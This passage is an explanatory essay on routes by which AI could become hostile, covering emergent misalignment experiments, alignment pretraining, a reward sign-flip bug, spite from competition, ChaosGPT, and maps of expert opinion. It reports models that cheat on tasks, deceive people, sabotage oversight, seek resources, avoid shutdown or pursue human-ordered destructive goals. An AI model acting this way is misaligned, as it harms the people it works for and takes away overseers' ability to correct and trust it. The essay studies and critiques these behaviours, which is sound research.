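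The table lists rates of misaligned answers from several experiments. The experiments used different questions and grading, so the rates don't show which kinds of training are more dangerous.

| Experiment | Extra training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, in Quanta Magazine | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Later study with bad advice, in Quanta Magazine | Medical, financial or extreme-sports advice | 40% |
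| Vetter and colleagues | Harmful medical, legal or security advice | 17–35% |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) | Medical, financial or sports advice | 27–35% |
| Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* | Unpopular but harmless tastes in art | 5.9% |

The last row counts against the idea that the models learned evil from evil examples. Gupta and colleagues also trained a model on crude toilet-related text and found a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Some of the apparent villainy may just be unusual training weakening the model's earlier safety training. When Gupta's team rescored the same answers with different AI graders and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many of the studies also rely on about 50 test questions, and some on fewer than ten.

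#### Easy to start and easy to stop

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment caused by the bad advice and to protect the model against another round of it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths match, a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. They concluded that both the misalignment and its reversal are brittle and depend on superficial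 features of the training data.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same result. The cure still works after the correction, but it doesn't last, which suggests that the bad character remains in the model and that further training could bring it back. The two interpretations are compatible. A developer who wants a permanent cure has reason to worry, but a disposition that a few dozen examples can switch off is very different from the settled hatred of AM in Ellison's story.

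Attempts to remove the character can also backfire. In an experiment from the same paper, researchers steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad examples. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because the training compensated by pushing harder in the opposite direction. According to PC Gamer, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have proposed the reverse, adding an "evil" persona artificially during training so that the model doesn't need to develop one itself.

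Nearly all these experiments grade only what a model says in answer to questions, and most answers from a misaligned model are still normal. Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that this makes the models "not coherent." If a person recommended poisoning husbands in one conversation out of five, we would assume they had the same intentions in the other four, but nobody has shown that these models' intentions persist in this way.

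In a more realistic experiment in OpenAI's paper, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more inclined to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though they scored zero on the main test for malicious answers. This behavior is worrying, but it resembles the reward hacking behind the attack on Hugging Face more than it resembles hatred.

### Do stories about evil AI make models evil?

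If a model learns to portray villains from human writing, stories about hostile AIs such as HAL and Skynet might also teach it how an AI is supposed to behave. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Testing it properly requires training similar models on different text, which is expensive.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on different text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the main training text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents about AIs facing difficult decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the training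 text and ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction and film plots.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers wrote artificial documents about some of the scenarios and kept the rest as a separate test.

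| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, with well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What models read about AI clearly affected their answers. The documents about bad AIs had only a small effect, moving the model's score from slightly below the 50% expected by chance to about 50%, and they made no difference to the other scenarios. The good examples had a much larger effect. This is encouraging because it is easier to add good examples to the training text than to remove every story about a hostile AI.

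The effect of the good examples also lasted through the later training that turned all four models into assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read about bad AIs now did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Perhaps having seen more bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for the later training to correct. When the researchers instead added the documents about bad AIs at a late stage, some of the harm lasted.

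The experiment is less informative about hatred, because its misaligned choices are mostly things like gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, and a model could make them all without wishing anyone harm. The removed text also included technical writing about AI safety, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from fiction. If the effect is real in larger models, articles warning about AI could contribute to it as much as films do.

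Tice and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained each version only once, used simple two-way choices, and couldn't test long tasks because their small models were unable to do them. The good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

In January 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that said Claude cheats to get high scores, and the models became more inclined to cheat. Ordinary assistant training afterwards removed the most serious cheating.

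Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. Many were about villains or domination, including fan pages about fictional characters, although others were political opinion pieces. The features therefore seem related to stories. But when the researchers rearranged the documents into questions and answers and fine-tuned models on them, even the most misaligned model gave misaligned answers only 4.6% of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent.

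They then had another AI write new questions and answers on the same themes, which raised the rate to as much as 10.4% with far less incoherence. The same procedure with randomly chosen documents gave about 4%, so both the dark themes and their presentation as an assistant's own answers mattered. A model trained on text about a villain may learn what villains are like without acting like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that bad fine-tuning links the role of assistant to a villain the model has already learned about.

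This was added late to models that had already been trained on much of the web, so it can't show what such stories do during the original training. Tice's experiment is better suited to that question. Together, the two make it plausible that stories provide characters for a hostile AI, but less plausible that stories alone would make an AI hostile.

### A reversed sign

The simplest way to build an AI that pursues the opposite of what people want is to misplace a minus sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers did this by mistake while training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. The training rewarded the model for text that people would like and penalized it for drifting too far from natural language.

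"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences," a 2019 paper from OpenAI, describes a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had introduced the bug while reorganizing their code. Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model's text, so the model was trained toward the worst ratings while still writing fluently. Human raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

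Nobody was hurt, and the model had no intention of harming its readers, but the case shows that a simple error can train a model to produce what people like least while remaining coherent. It also suggests that the more accurately a reward represents human welfare, the more harm a system could do if it learned to pursue the reverse.

A complete reversal would probably be easy to notice, though. Suppose the designers of the copper-mining AI intend U = G + 0.2H but accidentally reverse both terms, giving −G − 0.2H. The AI would try to make people suffer, but it would also try to mine as little copper as possible, and the owners would soon notice the lack of copper. Reversing only the part about people, which gives G − 0.2H, is more dangerous. This AI would run the mine well and harm people whenever it could do so without losing much copper. Ziegler's bug was closer to the complete reversal,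 and its effect was obvious to anyone who read the output.

In a later, deliberate experiment along these lines, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reasoning models with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one area, such as health advice. Many of the models also became misaligned on unrelated questions. Reversing the reward for a single task might therefore bring out a broader hostile character, though this experiment, too, measured answers rather than actions.

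Far more capable systems could still contain bugs that reverse their goals, because better AI doesn't guarantee correct code. The usual tests should catch a crude bug of this kind. An AI that understood the tests might hide its goal, but only if training gave it both the reversed goal and the ability to plan around the testers before anyone checked its behavior.

### Spite from competition

An AI might also learn to harm others because training rewarded it for doing so. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want. It might be spiteful to everyone, only to members of some group, or only to those who had wronged it.

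Competition between AIs could lead to hostility. Suppose two trading programs would normally earn 10 and 12, but the weaker one can start a price war that leaves it with 8 and its rival with 5. If the developers reward each program for what it earns, the weaker program loses 2 by starting the price war. But if they keep only the program that earns more, it has to start the price war to survive. After many rounds of such selection, the surviving programs might come to value harming their rivals for its own sake, and not only as a way to win.

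Macé and colleagues describe three other ways spite could arise. A reputation for spite can be useful, because others will give in to an agent that seems willing to suffer losses to hurt them. An AI that learns from people might copy their habit of taking revenge even when it does them no good. Or spite might simply result from an AI drawing the wrong lesson from its training, as the game character did when it learned to run right instead of going for the coin.

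An AI that learned to take revenge would come closest to the popular fear. If all the agents in a training group threaten to retaliate permanently against anyone who cheats, cheating might never occur. The agents would then never carry out the threat, so training would never correct them for being too harsh. Once deployed, such an AI might treat an attempt to shut it down as an offence and keep punishing people long after punishment had stopped being useful.

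Macé and colleagues don't present experiments, and they acknowledge their doubts. Nobody knows how an AI's final goals depend on the habits it picks up early in training, so removing competition from the training might make no difference. The evidence from humans is mixed. People everywhere take revenge, often in ways that don't deter anyone, but a general preference for hurting others even at great harm to oneself is rare. Chess programs have also trained in pure competition for years without any sign that they want to harm their opponents beyond beating them at chess.

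Competition between trading programs would mainly encourage spite towards other trading programs. For an AI to become spiteful towards people, it would have to compete with people in training or generalize from programs to people. But if a capable AI did become spiteful, the spite could last, because the AI would be less likely to achieve its current goals if they were changed.

The suggested remedies would take fairly little effort. Developers could judge agents by what they achieve instead of by whether they beat one another, replace some competitive games with other tasks, and filter vengeful examples out of the training data. Others may take advantage of an AI that they know won't retaliate, though Macé and colleagues think this effect would be small.

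### Hostility on human orders

People can also create a hostile AI on purpose, and in 2023 somebody tried. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model generate its own series of instructions. Auto-GPT was usually used to develop a business idea, but ChaosGPT's creator told it to destroy humanity and to play a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI. According to the article, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, use files, run code and exchange messages with other AI agents.

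ChaosGPT looked for nuclear weapons online and tried to win supporters on Twitter, according to Futurism. Both efforts failed because it had no way to acquire a weapon and few people were interested in its cause, so it was closer to a stunt than a real test of what AI could do to humanity.

It did show that a model can pursue a hostile goal that it didn't develop itself. All the hostility came from the instructions. Given its original instructions, the same software would have gone back to planning a business. By the definitions used here, this is misuse, because the AI was obeying a person. Its creator could have stopped it if he had changed his mind.

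That might not be true of a much more capable system. Someone could give an AI the goal of killing everyone, arrange for it to ignore later orders, and then die or lose control of it. No human would be left to arrest or persuade, and the AI would still want people dead after they had surrendered. The misuse would have become hostility in the strict sense. The small groups Critch and Tsimerman describe, who want everybody dead, would have a reason to do this, though such people may sound unlikely.

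Companies train their models to refuse such orders, and a model that follows its safety training would presumably have refused to be ChaosGPT. But Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that nothing prevents people from undoing a model's alignment if they can keep training it after its release. Emergent misalignment makes this easier, because training data full of bad medical advice looks less suspicious than instructions for mass murder.

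### How likely the routes are

There is very little evidence for the routes that could give an AI a lasting wish to harm. The routes with the most evidence mostly produce hostility that is shallow or comes from a human.

| Route | Evidence | What it has produced | In a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Repeated incidents with public chatbots | Threats and insults that depend on the conversation | Would probably continue, with more damage if the AI can act |
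| Emergent misalignment | Many experiments on different models | Malicious answers, usually a minority | Uncertain; the character might become more consistent or easier to remove |
| Stories about AI | Few experiments, mostly on small models | More misaligned choices, but not clearly hateful ones | Uncertain; later training may outweigh it |
| Reversed sign | One documented accident | Fluent text that people disliked | Could last if the AI hid it from testers |
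| Competitive training | Theory and comparison with humans | No demonstrated spite | Would probably last if it arose |
| Human orders | ChaosGPT and other misuse | Hostile plans that failed | Would become more dangerous as the AI became more capable |

If an AI ever attacks people because someone, human or AI, wants them hurt, the most likely cause seems to be a human order. The AI might never hate anyone in this case, though that would matter little to its victims. Such an attack requires an AI that is capable and obedient enough to carry it out, and a person with a sufficiently terrible aim. It doesn't depend on how goals form in a machine, which is an unsolved question.

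Emergent misalignment is the most interesting way an AI could become hostile without anyone intending it, because researchers can produce it at will and have some idea of how it works. Existing experiments don't show whether it gets worse as models improve. Betley's group found it more often in GPT-4o than in smaller OpenAI models, but other researchers have since produced it in models with fewer than a billion parameters. A more capable model might be better at recognizing that one piece of bad code is no reason to act with hostility in general. Or it might play a hostile character consistently, make plans in that role, and try to prevent anyone from training the behavior out.

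A better test would give such a model a long task and something to lose. Researchers could offer it chances to hurt people that would not help with the task, some at a loss to itself, and see whether it still took them after the conversation had changed subject. They could also tell it truthfully that nobody would try to shut it down or retrain it. A model that was only playing a part, or protecting itself, should mostly leave people alone. Continuing to hurt them even when it lost something by doing so would be much better evidence of a negative w than writing a recipe for poisoned muffins.

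## Maps of opinion from utopia to extinction

Few of the writers discussed so far expect an AI to hate anyone, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Several people have tried to sort the disagreement into a few types. Some of their maps list possible futures, while others group people by their beliefs or by what they stand to gain. Most of the people who made these maps also fall somewhere on them.

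### Twelve scenarios and five worlds

The longest list, in *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), describes twelve ways the distant future could turn out, depending on whether people build a superintelligence and what it does. The table's descriptions follow *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary published by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The summary doesn't list who is in charge in each scenario, but its descriptions mostly make it clear.

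| Scenario | What happens | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Nobody in particular |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve | The AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | The inhabitants |
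| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone from building another | People, within that limit |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happy and lets them feel in control | The AI |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents, for good or ill | Whoever holds it |
| Conquerors | AI decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them | The AI |
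| Descendants | AIs gradually replace people, who see them as worthy children | The AIs, in the end |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who lament their fate | The AI |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | The state |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish | People |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds a superintelligence | Nobody |

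The scenarios make more sense as options to choose from than as forecasts. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked the public which scenario they would prefer and who should be in control, and reported the answers of the first 14,866 people. These respondents had found the survey and chosen to take it, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes five possible futures. It borrows its format from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five possible worlds for the theory of computation. Aaronson and Barak arrange their futures as a decision tree. If AI progress stalls fairly soon, the result is AI-Fizzle, in which AI resembles nuclear power, a useful technology that disappointed its early enthusiasts.

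If AI doesn't fizzle, four scenarios remain. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, civilization continues in a recognizable form, and AI remains a tool with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Those effects are mostly good in Futurama. In AI-Dystopia, the same technology brings mass surveillance and unemployment, enriches a tiny elite, and removes an old check on tyranny, because machines carry out orders that people might refuse. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, superintelligent AIs are in charge and civilization is no longer recognizable. Singularia's AIs are benevolent and people live in abundance, but humanity dies out in Paperclipalypse because the AIs there aren't benevolent.

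A reader of the post noticed that this tree explains much of the hostility between two camps of people worried about AI. One camp is arguing about Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the other about Singularia and Paperclipalypse. For the first pair, Aaronson and Barak want competition policy and open science to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. For the second, they think ordinary rules would be unnecessary if the AIs turned out kind, and could delay extinction by only a few years if they didn't. They therefore suggest focusing on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is.

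That last step is doubtful. A few years could matter a lot if researchers used them to learn how to control the machines, which is roughly why Amodei asked for a slower pace in September 2026. Another commenter, Daniel Paleka, objected that the tree sorts outcomes, not the worlds that lead to them. Two nearly identical worlds might end up on different branches because of one decision by one person, so knowing the branches doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

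Aaronson and Barak put no probabilities on their worlds. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time, working on AI safety, and Barak joined the company later. They may have had reasons to prefer some worlds to others, but they don't appear to be promoting any of them, since their list includes both AI fizzling out and an apocalypse.

### Sorting people instead of futures

*Life 3.0* also maps opinion on when AI will match humans at every intellectual task and whether that will be good. Tegmark thinks everyone should take three schools of thought seriously. Digital utopians mostly expect human-level AI within twenty to a hundred years and are almost certain that it will go well. Techno-sceptics think it is hundreds of years away. Members of the beneficial-AI movement think it could arrive this century and could turn out well or badly, so safety research should start now. A fourth group, the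 Luddites, are sure of a bad outcome and oppose AI.

The most prominent utopian in Tegmark's account is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. At a party in July 2015, Page argued to Elon Musk that digital life is the natural next step in the evolution of the cosmos and that people should let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page at times accused him of favouring carbon over silicon. The sceptics include Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and he kept to that figure when Tegmark asked whether he meant 99%.

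Tegmark belongs to the beneficial-AI movement and gives it the most flattering name on the map. He cites no advocate for the Luddites. In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of the book, Impett points to the wealthy industrialists in the AI safety milieu and denies that it grew up naturally among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. Tegmark's account partly supports this. He writes that a handful of independent thinkers did most of the early work, and that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the Puerto Rico conference where leading AI researchers joined the effort.

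Another map is based entirely on money and power. In their 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders advise readers to look at the words people use. Doomsayers talk about safety, reformers about ethics or integrity, and warriors about security and competition with China.

Schneier and Sanders count Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the doomsayers and suggest that both are deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. The reformers include Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil, who have warned for years about biased algorithms. The warriors include Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, whose companies or investments could profit from rules that are expensive to follow or from military budgets. Schneier and Sanders largely side with the reformers and want a publicly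 run AI project to compete with the companies.

Some of their claims about motive are better supported than others. The one about the warriors is easy to check against the balance sheets, but the one about Hinton is a guess about his psychology, and he left Google in order to speak freely about the danger. Their case against the doomsayers depends mostly on a claim they take from Brooks, that existential risks will not be sudden and will leave time to change course. Evidence about people's motives cannot support that claim.

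In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build human-level AI, and they trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym covers transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority, among others. Gebru and Torres put people who promise an AI utopia in the same group as people who warn of extinction, and hold that both are describing the same imaginary machine. In their account, people outside this group want modest, testable systems with a defined purpose.

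Gebru and Torres both know the subject firsthand. Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and now runs a rival research institute. Torres argued against Michael Shermer in 2017 that superintelligence is a threat. The seven movements they describe do resemble one another, but a person can accept instrumental convergence without belonging to any of them, and eugenicists' approval would not make the argument for it any better or worse.

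*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts by what they predict, mainly about whether superintelligence is coming soon and whether anybody will be able to control it. Under the dominance doctrine, it is coming soon and can be controlled, so the first country or company to build one could disarm all the others at little risk and rule permanently. Under the extinction doctrine, it is coming soon but nobody will be able to control it, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many or most jobs without upsetting the basic order of economies and states.

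Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, fits the dominance doctrine. Yudkowsky fits extinction and LeCun fits replacement, but Amodei fits none of them. Amadori and colleagues put him under replacement because his essays describe a world that AI enriches without overturning. But they also cite him when they explain the hope, within the dominance doctrine, that democracies will lead, and they list his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, including from misuse, as 10–25%. They admit that many experts hedge across the doctrines. A larger gap is that no doctrine covers people who expect a superintelligence to take over and treat everyone very well, as Page more or less did.

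Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the other two work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Their classification puts almost everyone who takes superintelligence seriously in a doctrine about either conquest or extinction, which probably suits them.

### What experts believe when somebody asks them

These maps all draw on what prominent people have published. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field instead surveyed 111 less famous experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the sample were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

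Participants rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. Field found that the answers formed two clusters, a tool view and an agent view. People with the tool view tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with the agent view expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

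| Statement | All who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
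| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should consider them, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views, which is reasonable.

People who knew the safety literature were more likely to hold the agent view. Of those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

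Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The first pair of figures is weak evidence for this. Only 21% of the sample, or about 23 people, knew instrumental convergence that well, so 29% of them is about seven people, and three more would have closed the gap. The second pair is harder to attribute to chance. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's survey and knew the terms because of their work.

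Field also had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good summary should have changed them a little more, though a few minutes of reading is not much exposure to the subject.

### Utopia in its own terms

People at the hopeful end think that delaying AI also harms people. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cost lives that AI would have saved, and he likens those deaths to murder. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published a few months earlier, promises every child an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. In it he dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill people as a category error, because, he says, a machine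 will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is more specific. He imagines millions of copies of an AI more able than a Nobel laureate, working together like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that they could make fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years, curing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also explains that they would be held back because experiments and cell growth take time, and laws and habits change slowly. These limits make his optimism more credible than Andreessen's because readers can dispute them.

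Bostrom, who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has also written a detailed account of what life might be like if it goes well. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do all day if everything had gone right. People who no longer had paid work could turn to hobbies, exercise and raising children. The harder problem is that a mature technology could keep their bodies fit without exercise and might bring up their children better than they can, which would leave no practical reason to make an effort at anything. Bostrom is still cautiously hopeful, because people could enjoy themselves, keep up traditions and take on challenges for their own sake, as they do in games.

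Andreessen and Amodei both have a financial stake in the outcome. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Amodei runs one. Amadori and colleagues note Andreessen's speculation that venture capital might be the only occupation left when machines do everything else.

Some utopias have no lasting place for people. Page argued that life will have to be digital if it is ever to spread through the galaxy, and in his future humanity's descendants are machines. Tegmark's Descendants scenario is a gentle version of this replacement. Amodei, by contrast, imagines a future in which human children live to 150.

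### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject predictions of both utopia and extinction. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is trivial. They argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and that it will change the world only as fast as hospitals, banks and factories change how they work. Researchers may invent a new method in a year, but someone then has to turn it into products, and organizations have to reorganize around those products. Factories, for example, took decades to make good use of electric motors.

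Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence is the wrong thing to fear because intelligence isn't the same as power. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They think an AI with judgment poor enough to turn the world into paperclips would have failed at smaller jobs long before anyone gave it control of a factory. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and attacks than restrict who may build powerful models.

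Their reply to the paperclip story works against a stupid machine but less well against a deceptive one, which would do the small jobs properly until it was given the factory. The attack on Hugging Face can support either side. Competent agents did something nobody had asked for, on a scale their makers didn't expect, but faulty tasks and weak containment contributed heavily, and ordinary engineering can fix those. The slow spread of AI through the economy is also less reassuring if the dangerous systems are inside the laboratories, where adoption takes no time.

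Narayanan and Kapoor are hard to place on the older maps. Their view fits either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, depending on how well people govern, and Amadori and colleagues would presumably put it under "replacement". It is close to that of Tegmark's techno-sceptics, but those sceptics doubted that superhuman AI would arrive, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that its arrival would decide everything.

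### What utopians and pessimists share

In *AI Spectrum of Views*, Michael Edmondson of the New Jersey Institute of Technology arranges opinion along a line with six positions. The first is the sceptical view, that AI is overhyped and serves corporate power, followed by the cautious, adaptive, optimistic, exponential and apocalyptic views. The gloomiest view comes straight after the most enthusiastic one, which makes sense if the line measures how much power people expect AI to have.

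Andreessen is Edmondson's example of the exponential view. He has little in common with Yudkowsky, except that both expect AI to have very large effects. VICE's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence Is Not Real* argues that the people most afraid of superintelligence also believe that a friendly one could be wonderful. Tegmark, interviewed there, calls giving up on technology a recipe for suicide, since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe us out.

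Ordinary researchers also take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed researchers who had published AI papers and found that 59% of those who expected more bad than good from advanced AI still gave extremely good outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Both groups must include many people who build AI for a living and hope it goes well.

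Believers in superintelligence disagree about quite a narrow question. According to Amadori and colleagues, virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon, including adherents of the dominance doctrine and many heads of AI companies, agree that nobody could control one whose goals had turned out wrong. They differ over whether researchers will solve this problem in time. A utopian could become a doomsayer by changing his mind on that question alone, but to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor he would have to stop believing that superintelligence is feasible soon.

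### Where a hateful machine would go

None of the maps has a separate place for an AI that hates people. The table shows where one would have to go.

| Map | What it sorts | What it sorts by | Where a hateful AI would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, schools | People | How soon, and good or bad | Nowhere; motives play no part |
| Conn, on Tegmark's scenarios | Futures | Whether superintelligence exists and how it treats people | Conquerors, or a cruel Zookeeper |
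| Aaronson and Barak | Futures | Whether AI fizzles, whether civilization continues, good or bad | Paperclipalypse |
| Schneier and Sanders | People | Language and interests | Among the doomsayers' fears |
| Gebru and Torres | Movements | Shared ancestry | Among the family's fantasies |
| Amadori and colleagues | Experts | Whether superintelligence comes soon and stays under control | Extinction |
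| Field's survey | Experts | Which beliefs go together | The agent view |
| Edmondson | Views | From doubt to alarm | Apocalyptic |

In Conn's account, the Conquerors get rid of people because they see them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Removing a threat is instrumental hostility, and removing a waste of resources is indifference. "Nuisance" could mean irritation, but people call a wasps' nest a nuisance without hating wasps.

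Aaronson and Barak mention both motives. In Paperclipalypse the AIs are "actively opposed to human existence or else indifferent to it", and everybody dies in either case. A commenter called Primer objected to putting active opposition first, because readers would take it for the main idea and he knew of hardly anyone respectable who defended it. Schneier and Sanders mix the motives more thoroughly. In a single sentence, they illustrate the doomsayers' fear with both H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, servants that rebelled against their creators, and paperclip maximizers, which do not rebel.

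Even specialists use the word "hostile" loosely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers how likely each of five scenarios was, supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The scenario labelled "Superintelligence" involved a single system with goals "hostile to humanity". A respondent could rate it likely while imagining either a machine that hated people or one that wanted their resources. In Field's survey, by contrast, one expert said the top misconception about AI risk was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

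The maps can reasonably leave hatred out when the outcome is extinction, since everyone dies whatever the AI's motive. But the motive affects what happens to people who survive. Another of Aaronson and Barak's readers proposed a missing world called Suffocalypse, in which engineers get an AI to care just enough about humans to keep them alive, and it shuts them in tiny cages full of happy drugs or makes them fight in a boxing ring forever. Their fate would resemble that of AM's five captives. A botched attempt at kindness could produce this sixth world as easily as hatred could, so adding it wouldn't separate the two. The tree would need another branch for what the AI does with people who can no longer get in its way.

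### Six commentators on four axes

A map with more axes makes some of these disagreements easier to see. The table compares six people's expectations of how capable AI will become, how soon, who will control it and what it will want. Page's position is the one Tegmark heard in 2015, and Page may have changed his mind since. The other positions date from 2019 to 2025.

| Commentator | How capable | How soon | Who controls it | What it wants |
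|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Far beyond all of humanity | He gives no date, but fears it could be soon | Nobody | Strange things that leave no room for people |
| Page | Able to fill the galaxy with digital life | Probably within a century, like most of Tegmark's utopians | The digital minds themselves | Unspecified, but almost certainly good |
| Aschenbrenner | Enough to disarm any rival state | Human level around 2027, more soon after | The first government to get it, he hopes the American one | What its operators want, if they solve alignment |
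| Amodei | A country of geniuses | Within a few years | Companies and democratic governments | What training gives it, with a real chance of error |
| LeCun | Eventually smarter than people, though not by way of language models | Later than Aschenbrenner or Amodei expects | Engineers and users | Only what people build in |
| Narayanan | A powerful tool | Decades for the full effects | People and institutions | Nothing that matters, if people supervise it properly |

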